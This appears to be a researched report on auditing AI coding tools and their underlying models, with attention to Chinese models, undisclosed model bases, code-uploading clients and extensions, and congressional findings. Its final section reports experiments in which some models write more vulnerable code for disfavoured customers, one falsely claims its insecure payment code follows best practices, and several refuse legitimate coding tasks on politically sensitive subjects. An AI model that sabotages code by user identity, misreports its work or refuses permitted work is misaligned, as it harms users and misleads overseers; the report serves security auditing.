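# Auditing development environments for AI coding tools and the models behind them, including Chinese models

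## How an AI coding tool is put together, and what makes its model Chinese

An AI coding tool is any product that uses a language model to write, change or review code. Some are complete editors, some are extensions to an existing editor, some run in the terminal, and some work unattended on a supplier's servers and return finished changes. The buyer's contract and invoice name the tool, but they may not show which model wrote the code, who trained that model or whose computers it ran on, and all of this can change without a new contract. Auditing a development environment means establishing these facts. Chinese models have given these audits some urgency, because American suppliers now offer them inside ordinary products, and companies that write software for power grids, banks and armed forces have reasons to know whether they are using one.

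### The path of a request

Suppose an engineer at a power utility asks her code editor to add a range check to the readings from a substation's temperature sensors. The editor is the client. The agent software, often part of the same product, combines her sentence with standing instructions, the relevant source files and a list of actions open to the model, such as reading another file or running the tests. It sends all of this to the model as a request. The model returns either text or one of those actions. If it returns an action, the agent software carries it out, adds the result and sends everything again. One sentence from the engineer can lead to dozens of requests, many of them containing some of the utility's code.

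A request may pass through a gateway, a service that forwards it to one of several models or hosts. Anthropic's *LLM gateway configuration*, a guide for users of the company's terminal agent Claude Code, lists what companies want from a gateway: spending limits, a log of every exchange, a single place to keep access keys, and the freedom to switch providers "without code changes". Some gateways choose the host automatically. In the setup described in Vercel's *Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Fast with ZDR and US-based providers*, a developer always requests the same model identifier, and the gateway picks a hosting company and switches to another if that one fails. Customers who want to control this choice have to configure it. Zed's *Use a gateway* covers editor settings that restrict a request to certain hosts or rule out fallbacks. Other routers choose the model as well. Nexus, from Fireworks AI,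 an American company that runs other developers' models, scores the difficulty of each turn in a session. It sends routine work to an open model and harder work to the customer's usual provider, so two successive answers in one session can come from models by different developers.

The host is the company whose computers run the model. It may be the model's developer, a large cloud company or a specialist such as Fireworks AI, and it may differ from the company that sends the bill. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached Microsoft's Foundry platform in July 2026, Microsoft handled procurement, identity, billing and governance while Fireworks AI ran the model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). In its catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, Microsoft warns that customer data will leave its systems and that its documentation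 on data residency does not apply. An auditor who saw only the Azure bill could easily conclude that Microsoft ran the model.

The host runs the served model, which produces the answer. This model has usually been trained in stages. A developer trains a base model on a very large body of text and code, and then that developer or somebody else trains it further for a purpose such as programming. Moonshot, a Beijing company, made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text and images), according to Microsoft's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Moonshot's later K2.7 Code builds on K2.6, according to Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K2.7-Code*.

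Outsiders can extend such a chain when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the numbers learned in training, and run or modify them. They can give the new model any name they like. Fireworks AI lets customers retrain all the parameters of Kimi K2.5, and the company that makes the Cursor editor built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot base.

None of these lower layers can be inferred from the tool's name. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Claude Code* explains how to run Anthropic's agent on the Chinese developer's models. The user sets the variable ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL to DeepSeek's address, supplies a DeepSeek key and starts the program as before. If the program still requests Claude models by name, DeepSeek substitutes deepseek-v4-pro for names that begin with claude-opus and deepseek-flash for names that begin with claude-sonnet or claude-haiku. An American program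 can therefore send a request for Claude and receive code from a Chinese model. Docker explains how to point the same variable at a local model on the user's own machine. Users of the agent OpenCode can display one name for a model and send the provider a different identifier.

The layers also change without any developer changing a setting. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Moonshot, hosted by several cloud companies. The host can depend on the subscription, as with inline suggestions, which run on Microsoft's Azure for business customers and on Fireworks AI for free and student accounts. In July 2026 GitHub (2026) added Kimi K2.7 Code, the first open-weight model in Copilot's menu, and hosted it on Azure. It hosts the successor, Kimi K3, on Fireworks AI. In September GitHub (2026) gave a month's notice that it would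 remove K2.7 Code on October 2 and suggested K3 instead. A team that switched to K3 kept the same tool and model developer, but its code began going to Fireworks AI instead of Azure.

### Four questions of origin

In this report, a Chinese model is one trained by a developer based in China, or one further trained from such a model, regardless of who hosts it or what it is called. People also use the label for services on Chinese servers and for editors from Chinese companies, which raise different concerns. It helps to ask separately who trained the base model, who trained it further, who hosts it, and who runs the tool.

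Both questions about training matter because training can leave habits in a model's weights that its user never sees written down, such as omitting a check on input, sometimes only in certain circumstances. The consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) raised this concern about Chinese models in American software. In its tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced roughly 130 percent more vulnerabilities when the prompt placed the user in the US government, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The firm did not claim to have shown backdoors, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had a lower vulnerability score than the American model in the comparison. A model's origin is therefore a reason to test it, but a poor substitute for testing. Further training can weaken an inherited habit or add a new one, so knowing that an American company did the last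 stage of training does not settle which habits remain from the base model.

Whether data reaches servers in China depends first on the host. DeepSeek's privacy policy (2026) states that the company collects, processes and stores personal data in the People's Republic of China. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* explains that the Chinese company is the sole controller of the data from the moment of collection, with no European or American company in between. The policy concerns personal data, which source code often is not, but DeepSeek's terms for developers name no other location for code.

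Those terms also illustrate the legal exposure a customer can face. The law of mainland China governs DeepSeek's (2025) terms for its programming interface, and disputes that negotiation fails to resolve go to a court with jurisdiction over the company's registered office in Hangzhou. Customers promise that their inputs contain nothing that requires an export licence, and DeepSeek undertakes to report suspected illegal activity to the authorities and cooperate with their investigations. A customer of an American host has a different contract, but a government or a client may still restrict Chinese models wherever they run. Booz Allen recommends that the US government and critical infrastructure ban models that nobody can prove trustworthy, and such a ban could cover a Chinese model in an American data centre. The contracting party's nationality can also differ from the developer's. Z.ai is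 the international brand of the Beijing developer Zhipu, but its *Privacy Policy* names a company registered in Singapore as the service provider for individual users.

An organisation depends on both the model's host and the maker of the tool, and either can withdraw what it provides. DeepSeek reserves the right to modify, suspend or terminate its service. The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door* reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. American suppliers also retire models, and GitHub's September retirement notice covered two Gemini models and a Claude model along with Kimi. An organisation that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them, but it still relies on the developer for improvements.

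The maker of the tool also matters for data. The usual focus on models is a little misleading here, because the client can read everything in the developer's working folder and send it to places that have nothing to do with the model. In September 2026 a Chinese developer, ferstar (2026), described in *Inside ZCode* what he had found on his own disk after using ZCode, Zhipu's coding environment. Whenever he was logged in, ZCode packed his project with its full version history, encrypted it and tried to send it to Alibaba's cloud storage. One archive of 313 megabytes had failed to upload 564 times. Only Zhipu's servers held the key to decrypt it. *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) reports that a smaller file had already been uploaded, and that the company traced the behaviour to an indexing feature that was on by default. According to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed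 repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026), Zhipu has since removed the feature and the upload paths and published ZCode's source code, but it has not published the full audit reports or an account of who had access to the data in the meantime.

Chinese authorities have made a similar complaint about an American client. China's National Vulnerability Database warned that versions of Claude Code could send users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without consent, The Next Web reports. Anthropic acknowledged a tracking mechanism and described it as an experiment to stop others from copying its models.

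### Four configurations compared

The table applies the questions to four setups a developer could use today. For models that work with many tools, the table shows the setup with Claude Code.

| Configuration | Who trained the base model | Who trained it further | Who hosts it | Who runs the tool | Chinese model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 in GitHub Copilot | Moonshot AI (China) | Moonshot AI | Fireworks AI (US) | GitHub (US) | Yes |
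| DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, in China | Anthropic (US) | Yes |
| ZCode set to an OpenAI model | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI | OpenAI, if the user enters its address | Zhipu (China) | No |
| Qwen3-Coder on a local machine | Alibaba (China) | Alibaba, or whoever modified the downloaded copy | The organisation itself | Anthropic (US) | Yes |

The main unresolved question about Kimi K3 in Copilot concerns its weights. GitHub's hosting documentation states that GitHub does not send customers' prompts to the original developers of open-weight models, and Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3* states that the host retains no data by default. Both are suppliers' commitments, and customers cannot observe the route their prompts take. Fireworks AI sells US-only endpoints as an option, but GitHub's announcement of K3 names the host and not the country, so a customer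 with strict rules on location would have to ask where prompts are processed.

The DeepSeek service combines all four risks. A developer can use it through an American client, in which case a search for Chinese software on her computer would find none.

ZCode is the opposite case. The Next Web reports that it can switch to OpenAI and Google models mid-project. It also accepts any provider that uses the OpenAI or Anthropic request format, according to the hands-on guide *Use OpenCode Go models in ZCode*. When the user selects an OpenAI model, no Chinese model writes any code. But the upload process that ferstar reconstructed did not depend on the choice of model, so a ban on Chinese models would have left a logged-in ZCode user's repository just as exposed.

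Running Qwen locally addresses the data risk by keeping prompts on the organisation's own hardware, but code stays in-house only if the organisation also controls what the client and the agent software may send out. BGR noted that a user who runs DeepSeek's early models on a laptop is not connecting to DeepSeek's servers. A model only turns input into output and cannot open a network connection by itself. The agent software can, and it acts on what the model returns. If the agent may run any command, it can copy files to an outside address whether the model is local or remote.

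Self-hosting does not change a model's weights, so if training has made the model prone to write a certain flaw, that tendency remains. Self-hosting does make testing easier, since the organisation can keep one version fixed and examine it for as long as it likes. For the largest models, though, self-hosting is impractical for most organisations. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, according to Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*. Fireworks AI has an interest in discouraging customers from hosting the model themselves, but few engineering teams own hardware on that scale.

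### Sensitive workflows and the questions of an audit

How much this matters depends on the code. A sensitive workflow is development work whose code, if flawed or exposed, could harm safety, essential services, national security or protected data. At a power utility, the software that sets the trip thresholds of protective relays qualifies, because an error there can damage equipment or cut power to a district, but the recruitment website normally does not. At a bank, the code that authorises payments qualifies because a flaw can allow unauthorised payments and a leaked copy of the fraud rules can help a thief avoid triggering them. For a defence contractor, exposure alone may cause the harm. Radar software can be free of errors and still be subject to export control, and an engineer who pastes it into DeepSeek's service may break her own country's law as well as DeepSeek's terms.

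Such a workflow includes more than the file open on the screen. Stan points out, in discussing ZCode, that a repository's history keeps abandoned branches, the names of internal machines, and passwords that were committed and later revoked. If a developer's tool reads the whole repository, she is doing sensitive work even when she edits a harmless script beside the relay settings.

For each sensitive workflow, an audit asks three questions:

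- Which tools do developers use, including those they installed themselves, and with what settings?
- Which models answered their requests, from which base models and on whose computers, and between what dates?
- Which code in the repository came from those models?

Answering one of these questions gives only limited help with the next. An inventory that lists Claude Code doesn't show whether the tool was running Claude or DeepSeek, and a complete log of a model's answers doesn't show which of them a developer kept, rewrote or threw away. Booz Allen considers code from Chinese models "untraceable and unmitigable" once developers have built it into delivered systems. If the firm is even partly right, an organisation has to keep records while its developers are still writing the code.

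## Reported cases and usage figures

Nobody has reliable figures on how often suppliers conceal the model behind an AI coding tool, or on how many developers already use Chinese models. Developers, security researchers and congressional investigators have documented a handful of cases in some detail. Many usage figures exist, but most don't measure how much code is written with a particular model.

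### Models sold under another name

The best-documented case is Composer 2, which Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor editor, launched on March 19, 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the launch post called the model "frontier-level" for coding and gave prices and benchmark scores but named no outside model. The post credited the improvement over Composer 1.5 to the company's first run of continued pretraining, which means further training of an existing model on a large body of text. A specialist might have asked which existing model that was, but most customers had no reason to.

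A developer who posts on X as Fynn identified the model behind Cursor's Composer 2 within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn routed Cursor's requests through a debug proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and displays the traffic. One request contained the model identifier `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. In that identifier, "kimi-k2p5" appears to refer to Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers adjust it according to the results. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery.

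The identifier came from Cursor's own software, so it was good evidence of which model the software had requested. It did not prove which model had produced the response, because a host can map one model name to another, as DeepSeek does when Claude Code requests a Claude model. Lee Robinson, Anysphere's vice president of developer education, confirmed the Kimi base the same day. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model. On March 20 Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot added that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's training and hosting platform, under an authorised commercial partnership.

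Fynn's method worked only briefly. VentureBeat reports that Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception, and Anysphere quickly patched Composer 2 to block it too. An auditor using the same proxy a week earlier or later would probably have learned nothing about the base model.

Later in March, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explained the choice. The team compared candidate models on how well they predicted Anysphere's own code, how much they knew about programming, and how well they kept track of changing values. It also considered how efficiently they would run, but did not list the security of the code they wrote among its criteria. The team then trained Kimi K2.5 further, first on a mixture consisting mostly of code and then by reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

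Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Anysphere's own training. The Decoder instead applies the quarter to pretraining alone. Such figures measure computing power and don't show how much of the base model's behaviour remains.

Anysphere kept its promise with Composer 2.5, which it released on May 18 (handyai, 2026, *Model Drop*). Cursor's announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, lists the Kimi K2.5 base among the new model's features and makes Composer 2.5 the default in the model menu. So disclosure did not reduce the use of the Chinese base, and a developer who never opened the menu could now be using it without having chosen it. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, also mentions a much larger model that the company is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, which would have no Moonshot base. According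 to a banner on the same page, Cursor has become Grok Build. An organisation that approved "Cursor" in March 2026 may therefore find a different product name on its developers' machines, and eventually a model with a different origin.

The evidence about Windsurf, a competing American editor, is weaker. In late 2025 Windsurf launched SWE-1.5 as its own model. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* reports that Z.ai's official X account reposted the announcement with congratulations, and that Windsurf then confirmed that Z.ai had provided the core model. The article quotes no statement from Windsurf and does not specify which Z.ai model Windsurf used. SWE-1.5 is probably built on a Z.ai model, but an organisation that needs to be certain should get a written answer from Windsurf.

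KrASIA makes a similar claim about the first version of Composer, which launched at about the same time, but the evidence is even weaker. Developers in several countries had noticed Chinese text in the code it generated. This suggests that the model was trained on a good deal of Chinese, but American models are also trained on Chinese text, so it doesn't show who developed the model.

These discoveries depended on accidents. Anysphere had left a readable name in its traffic, and a supplier's social media account had congratulated a customer. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote, and if Anysphere had done so, the proxy would have shown a meaningless label. The cases prove that well-known suppliers have sold models built on Chinese ones without naming the base, but not how common the practice is, because suppliers who hide the origin more carefully go undetected. Estimating a rate would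 require choosing a set of tools in advance, establishing the base model of each, and counting how many suppliers had disclosed it.

### Tools that copied code

Zhipu's ZCode uploaded developers' projects to Alibaba's cloud storage without telling them. *Your AI Coding Assistant Has the Keys to the Repo* (Smith, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting that the privacy policy did not disclose the uploads and that there was no switch to turn them off. The blogger ferstar discovered them because his disk was filling up. He traced the activity to ZCode's background processes and worked out what they were packing. The archives contained the project and its version history, cached large files, the local log of where each branch had pointed, and the application's global settings.

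The uploads supported an indexing feature that let users return to earlier states of a session and generate documentation from their code. A local index might have served the same purpose. The feature explains why the tool handled whole projects, but not why the privacy policy didn't mention the uploads.

On September 18, 2026, after a week of complaints, Zhipu apologised and said it had deleted the data. Many users were unconvinced because only Zhipu could decrypt the archives and nobody outside the company could check what they had contained. On September 21, it disabled the upload mechanism, published the source code, deleted the related cloud storage and added options under which it retains no data. It also commissioned assessments from the security firm NSFOCUS and from a research academy affiliated with China's industry ministry. According to Zhipu, NSFOCUS confirmed that both the data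 and the storage container were gone. Such an inspection can show that nothing remains in a particular place, but it is poor evidence about whether anyone copied the data beforehand.

Chengming Technology, a customer, said that ZCode had uploaded six of its workspaces, including database passwords and employees' personal information. Smith notes that the company later withdrew the complaint, citing "wrong evidence" without further explanation. The upload mechanism is well established, because ferstar found its traces and Zhipu admitted to it and removed it, but there is no such confirmation of Chengming's losses.

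The security writer Bruce Schneier brought an earlier case to a wide audience in *AI Coding Assistants Secretly Copying All Code to China* (Schneier, 2026), which drew on research by the security company Koi. Schneier's title is broader than Koi's finding. Koi's *MaliciousCorgi* concerns two extensions for Microsoft's VS Code editor, "ChatGPT - 中文版" (Chinese edition), with 1.35 million installs, and ChatMoss, also called CodeMoss, with about 150,000. Both worked as the coding assistants their publishers advertised, suggesting code and explaining errors.

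An extension that completes code has to send some of it to a model, and these sent about 20 lines around the cursor. Koi's automated scanner flagged them, and its researchers found three further channels in the code:

- When a developer opened a file, the extension read the whole file, encoded it and passed it to a hidden web page inside the editor for transmission. It did the same after every edit.
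- The publisher's server could send a command that made the extension collect up to 50 files from the project, of any type except images, without any action by the developer.
- An invisible frame loaded four commercial analytics packages, which could identify the device and record the developer's behaviour.

Koi says the data went to servers in China without notice or consent. The Hacker News' *Malicious VS Code AI Extensions* (2026) quotes Koi researcher Tuval Admoni, who said both extensions contained "identical malicious code" under different publisher names. Koi's account includes no reply from either publisher, and both extensions were still in Microsoft's marketplace when the account was published.

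Koi sells software that scans extensions, so it benefits from alarming findings, but it published code excerpts and the extensions' identifiers, which let others check its claims. The excerpts are stronger evidence of what the extensions could do than of what they took. Koi explains how the server could trigger the collection of 50 files but does not document a case in which this happened. It also refers to 1.5 million affected developers, but the marketplace figure counts installs, and one developer can have several.

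Koi does not say which model the extensions used, and one of the two had ChatGPT in its name. As with ZCode, a company that checked only where its models came from would have missed the copying.

### What the House committees learned

On April 29, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models. They extended the inquiry to the delivery company DoorDash on July 31, according to Prokerala's *American company faces China AI scrutiny*, and published a joint report on November 20.

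Investigators learned of these companies from news coverage and public statements, not from a search of the economy for Chinese models. Composer 2 had been in the news for a month. Airbnb had said publicly that it relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", and the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) excerpts the letter in which the chairmen quoted that remark. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reports that the letter to DoorDash cited a post on X by the founder Andy Fang. The article, from a Chinese state newspaper, also quotes experts who call the inquiry politically driven. The report itself describes the three companies as illustrative, and they can't be used to estimate how many American firms use Chinese models.

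In the foreword to the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen describe the access the committees gained over seven months through document requests, briefings, written answers and reviews of internal evaluation records. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. All of this evidence is documents and testimony. The foreword mentions no inspection of the companies' servers or network traffic, so the details about each company depend largely on what that company disclosed.

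Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One supports an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). These are customer-service systems, so the figures are not evidence about coding.

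DoorDash's answers come closer to what an internal audit would produce. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on a scale it called "non-trivial", meaning each had cost $5,000 or more to run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch most other uses to different models almost at once. The $5,000 threshold makes sense for accounting, but a security audit needs a different one, because an engineer can rewrite a safety-critical function with a local model for a few cents of electricity.

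The committees added little to the public record about the identity of Anysphere's base model. They cited the company's technical report and press coverage, and noted that the Moonshot base became public only after an independent developer identified it.

The committees' first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. This is largely because anyone can download open weights without signing a contract or paying the developer, and Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had done neither. A company can therefore pay Chinese suppliers nothing while Chinese models handle hundreds of thousands of its customer interactions. According to the foreword, renamed copies can also pass into other products without disclosure of their origin. Composer 2 fits most of that description, though Anysphere had a commercial arrangement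 through Fireworks AI. The committees' remedies include an AI bill of materials, which is a structured list of the models in a product.

When the inquiry began in April, Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could give the Chinese government data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere. By November, however, the committees accepted that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the models run on American servers, IANS reports. They were still concerned about what training might have left in the weights, which is hard to determine from documents and briefings provided by companies that use the models.

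The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) offers less on critical infrastructure than its tone suggests. None of its three case studies is a utility, and they contain little information about which models engineers use on internal code. The investigation concentrated on consumer platforms, according to the report. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, may still be right in what he told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies and utilities will ignore security in pursuit of a lower initial cost.

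### How widely developers use Chinese models

Surveys provide the most direct figures on coding tools. In a 2026 survey by Black Duck, which sells software for finding flaws in code, 97 percent of respondents used AI coding assistants and 88 percent used more than one, but only 30 percent of teams had full governance of them. The first two figures suggest that auditors should expect several tools per team. The third depends on what respondents consider full governance, and Black Duck has a commercial interest in it because it sells products to people who lack such governance. Respondents can also report only what they know. A manager may be unaware of an extension that a developer installed last week, and in the hours after Composer 2's launch, even a careful Cursor user could not have known that Moonshot was involved.

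Downloads avoid this problem because a platform can count them without asking anybody. According to the House report, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year on the leading repository of open models, apparently Hugging Face. That share covers only open models, so it excludes the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which many coding tools use. A download is also a weak sign of use. A test server that fetches a fresh copy every night can add hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that fetches a model once and serves it to a million people may add one. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concludes that Chinese open models seem to be pulling ahead of American ones in reach, but calls adoption inherently hard to measure.

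OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many developers, counts the tokens that pass through it, which is closer to a measure of use. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reports that in the week of August 3 Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens there and American models 9.17 trillion, which gives Chinese models 79 percent of the two countries' combined total. The growth rates in the same article imply that this share was about 87 percent a week earlier and fell because American use more than doubled, so the 79 percent figure should not be quoted as stable.

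OpenRouter's figures are relevant to programming, since four of the five products that used it most in September 2025 were coding tools, KrASIA reports. But its customers chose a service that makes it easy to compare prices and switch models, which probably favours cheap Chinese ones. Its totals also exclude models that companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, use through GitHub Copilot, or run on their own machines.

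Reports that repeat such figures often omit what was measured. The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, an article about a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, says that Chinese models dominate "worldwide usage rankings" on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, but popularity on a download site like Hugging Face is not usage in the sense that OpenRouter measures. The House chairmen's April letter to Anysphere cited reported estimates that Chinese models had grown from 1 percent of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30 percent at the end of 2025. There is no direct measure of the world's AI workloads, especially for models running on private servers, so any such figure must be extrapolated from observed traffic.

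The claim that 80 percent of American startups use Chinese models comes from a narrower remark that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made to The Economist in 2025. He guessed that a startup that pitched to his firm and built on open models had an 80 percent chance of using a Chinese one. This was an experienced investor's impression of one firm's applicants. It excluded startups that used only closed models and was not specific to coding tools.

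Almost none of these counts would have included Composer 2. Anysphere accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, so Cursor's users had no reason to download the weights from Hugging Face. They used Composer inside Cursor, so their requests would not normally have appeared under Moonshot's name on OpenRouter. Cursor had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers at the time, according to Bloomberg figures cited by The Decoder, though not all of them used Composer. The counts can also overstate use. DoorDash's engineers downloaded some Chinese models only to evaluate them, and each download could count towards a national share even if none of the company's software depended on the model.

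## Experiments on whether Chinese models write less secure code

Three companies have published experiments on whether Chinese models write less secure code for some customers than for others. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) covers DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with an American one. Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, and Luria (2026) describes that experiment in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*. All three companies found that at least one Chinese model wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned certain customers or causes, mostly ones that Beijing opposes. These results are a good reason to test a model before using it on sensitive work, but the size of the effect is uncertain,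 and none of the experiments shows that anyone intended it.

Researchers generally ask a model for the same program many times and change only a phrase in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The phrase may say that the code is "for a Uyghur human rights group" or "for a personal blog". It has no bearing on the programming task, so any difference in security between the two sets of programs has to come from the phrase or from chance. Each version needs many runs because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same.

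| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Qwen3-Coder (30 billion parameters) |
| Tasks | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| Runs | 30,250 per model | 3,389, of which 1,016 scored | 1,160 per version of the model |
| Judge of the code | A language model | Code scanners, a language model and pattern searches | Attacks on the running program |
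| Main result | Vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% | Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose 130% | Hackable programs: 70% against 59% |

### How much the code changed

CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and database access. With no added context in the prompt, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases. When the prompt described the work as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 percent. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms. CrowdStrike describes it as "almost 50%" in one place and "up to 50%" in another.

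Some of the failures were serious. When asked for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote passwords and keys directly into the program, handled users' data unsafely and produced invalid PHP, but told the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. CrowdStrike also gave it a larger task, a web application for a Uyghur community. The application had working sign-up forms and an administrator's panel but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. A football fan club's site, which CrowdStrike requested for comparison, had milder flaws.

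The Tibetan control system was one of 121 combinations of phrases, and CrowdStrike gave no rates for the others. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected the company of picking the worst result. Some caution is justified because of the number of comparisons. Each combination had 250 runs, and a gap this large between two such groups would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. That would be fairly good evidence from a single comparison chosen in advance, but among 120 comparisons, chance alone should produce about six that pass the usual 5 percent threshold.

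CrowdStrike's design was better than its headline figure. The list of phrases suggests that the company combined nine political settings, one of which had no political content, with twelve general kinds of customer, and then added thirteen named organisations. That makes 121 phrases and would give each political setting 3,000 runs, enough to detect quite small effects. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure. If it published the average for each setting, readers could see by how much.

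Booz Allen tested newer models and found that when the system prompt named a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent, MiniMax M2.5's by 20 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 5 percent. The score for Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, did not change, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 18 percent. The score also depends on how many flaws each program contains and how the judges weigh them, so a score that more than doubles doesn't mean that attackers could break into more than twice as many programs.

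Booz Allen counts DeepSeek V4-Pro among the three Chinese models that got worse, but a 5 percent change could easily be noise, and the charts don't show margins of error or the number of runs behind each bar. Claude's improvement is also hard to interpret. In Booz Allen's webinar *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, one of the researchers said that Claude wrote a lot more code when the customer was a federal agency. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* describes Kimi's result as a vulnerability "density". If the firm divided the number of flaws by the length of the code, longer programs could account for some of Claude's improvement.

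The firm's counts do not agree either. The main report and a press release from Booz Allen (2026) refer to more than 2,800 trials, while the appendix gives 3,389 and says the researchers scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities "due to refusals". Refusals could explain all the unscored trials only if the models refused 70 percent of the time, but their average refusal rate was about 35 percent on tasks written to provoke refusals. One of the eight tasks asked for an audit of existing code, and the published findings leave out prompts in Mandarin, so the trials may have gone unscored for several reasons.

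The 1,016 scored runs come to about 200 per model, or seven or eight for each of the study's 27 phrases if they were spread evenly. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the federal-agency result probably comes from more runs, but even 15 repetitions of all seven code-writing tasks would give only 105. Refusals can also distort the comparison. If a model refuses some tasks for one customer but accepts them for another, the two sets of programs cover different tasks.

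For an electricity company, the most relevant of the 27 phrases is "for a US critical-infrastructure operator (power grid)". Booz Allen tested this phrase, but its chart of changes shows only the federal agency.

Hirundo set a stricter standard for what counts as a flaw by requiring a successful attack, which rules out the false alarms a scanner can raise. It asked Qwen3-Coder to build a web service in which users register, log in and store a secret. The task comes from *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can write complete server programs that are both correct and secure. Hirundo ran each program, attacked it with ready-made exploits and called it hackable if at least one attack succeeded.

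The attacks broke 70 percent of the programs written for a US defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Hirundo advertises this difference as a 19 percent increase. Nearly half the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. Even with an added instruction to write secure code, 74 percent of the US contractor's programs were hackable, compared with 59 percent for neutral customers.

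Hirundo's evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in its title. According to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the company chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of eleven. The three reported gaps also involve different pairs of customers and two measures. Pairing four kinds of customer on two measures allows twelve comparisons, even without a security instruction, so readers need to know which ones Hirundo chose in advance.

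Buyers should probably worry more about the lower figure. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that the model failed more than half the time even for the favoured customer. An organisation of any nationality would be in trouble if it shipped such code without further checks.

### Refusals

Chinese models also refuse some coding tasks. Booz Allen wrote tasks for imaginary US government users on subjects sensitive in China, such as an FBI application for Chinese whistleblowers or a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. Help Net Security reports average refusal rates of 80 percent for MiniMax M2.5, 54 percent for Qwen3-Coder, 32 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 8 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with 2 percent for Claude.

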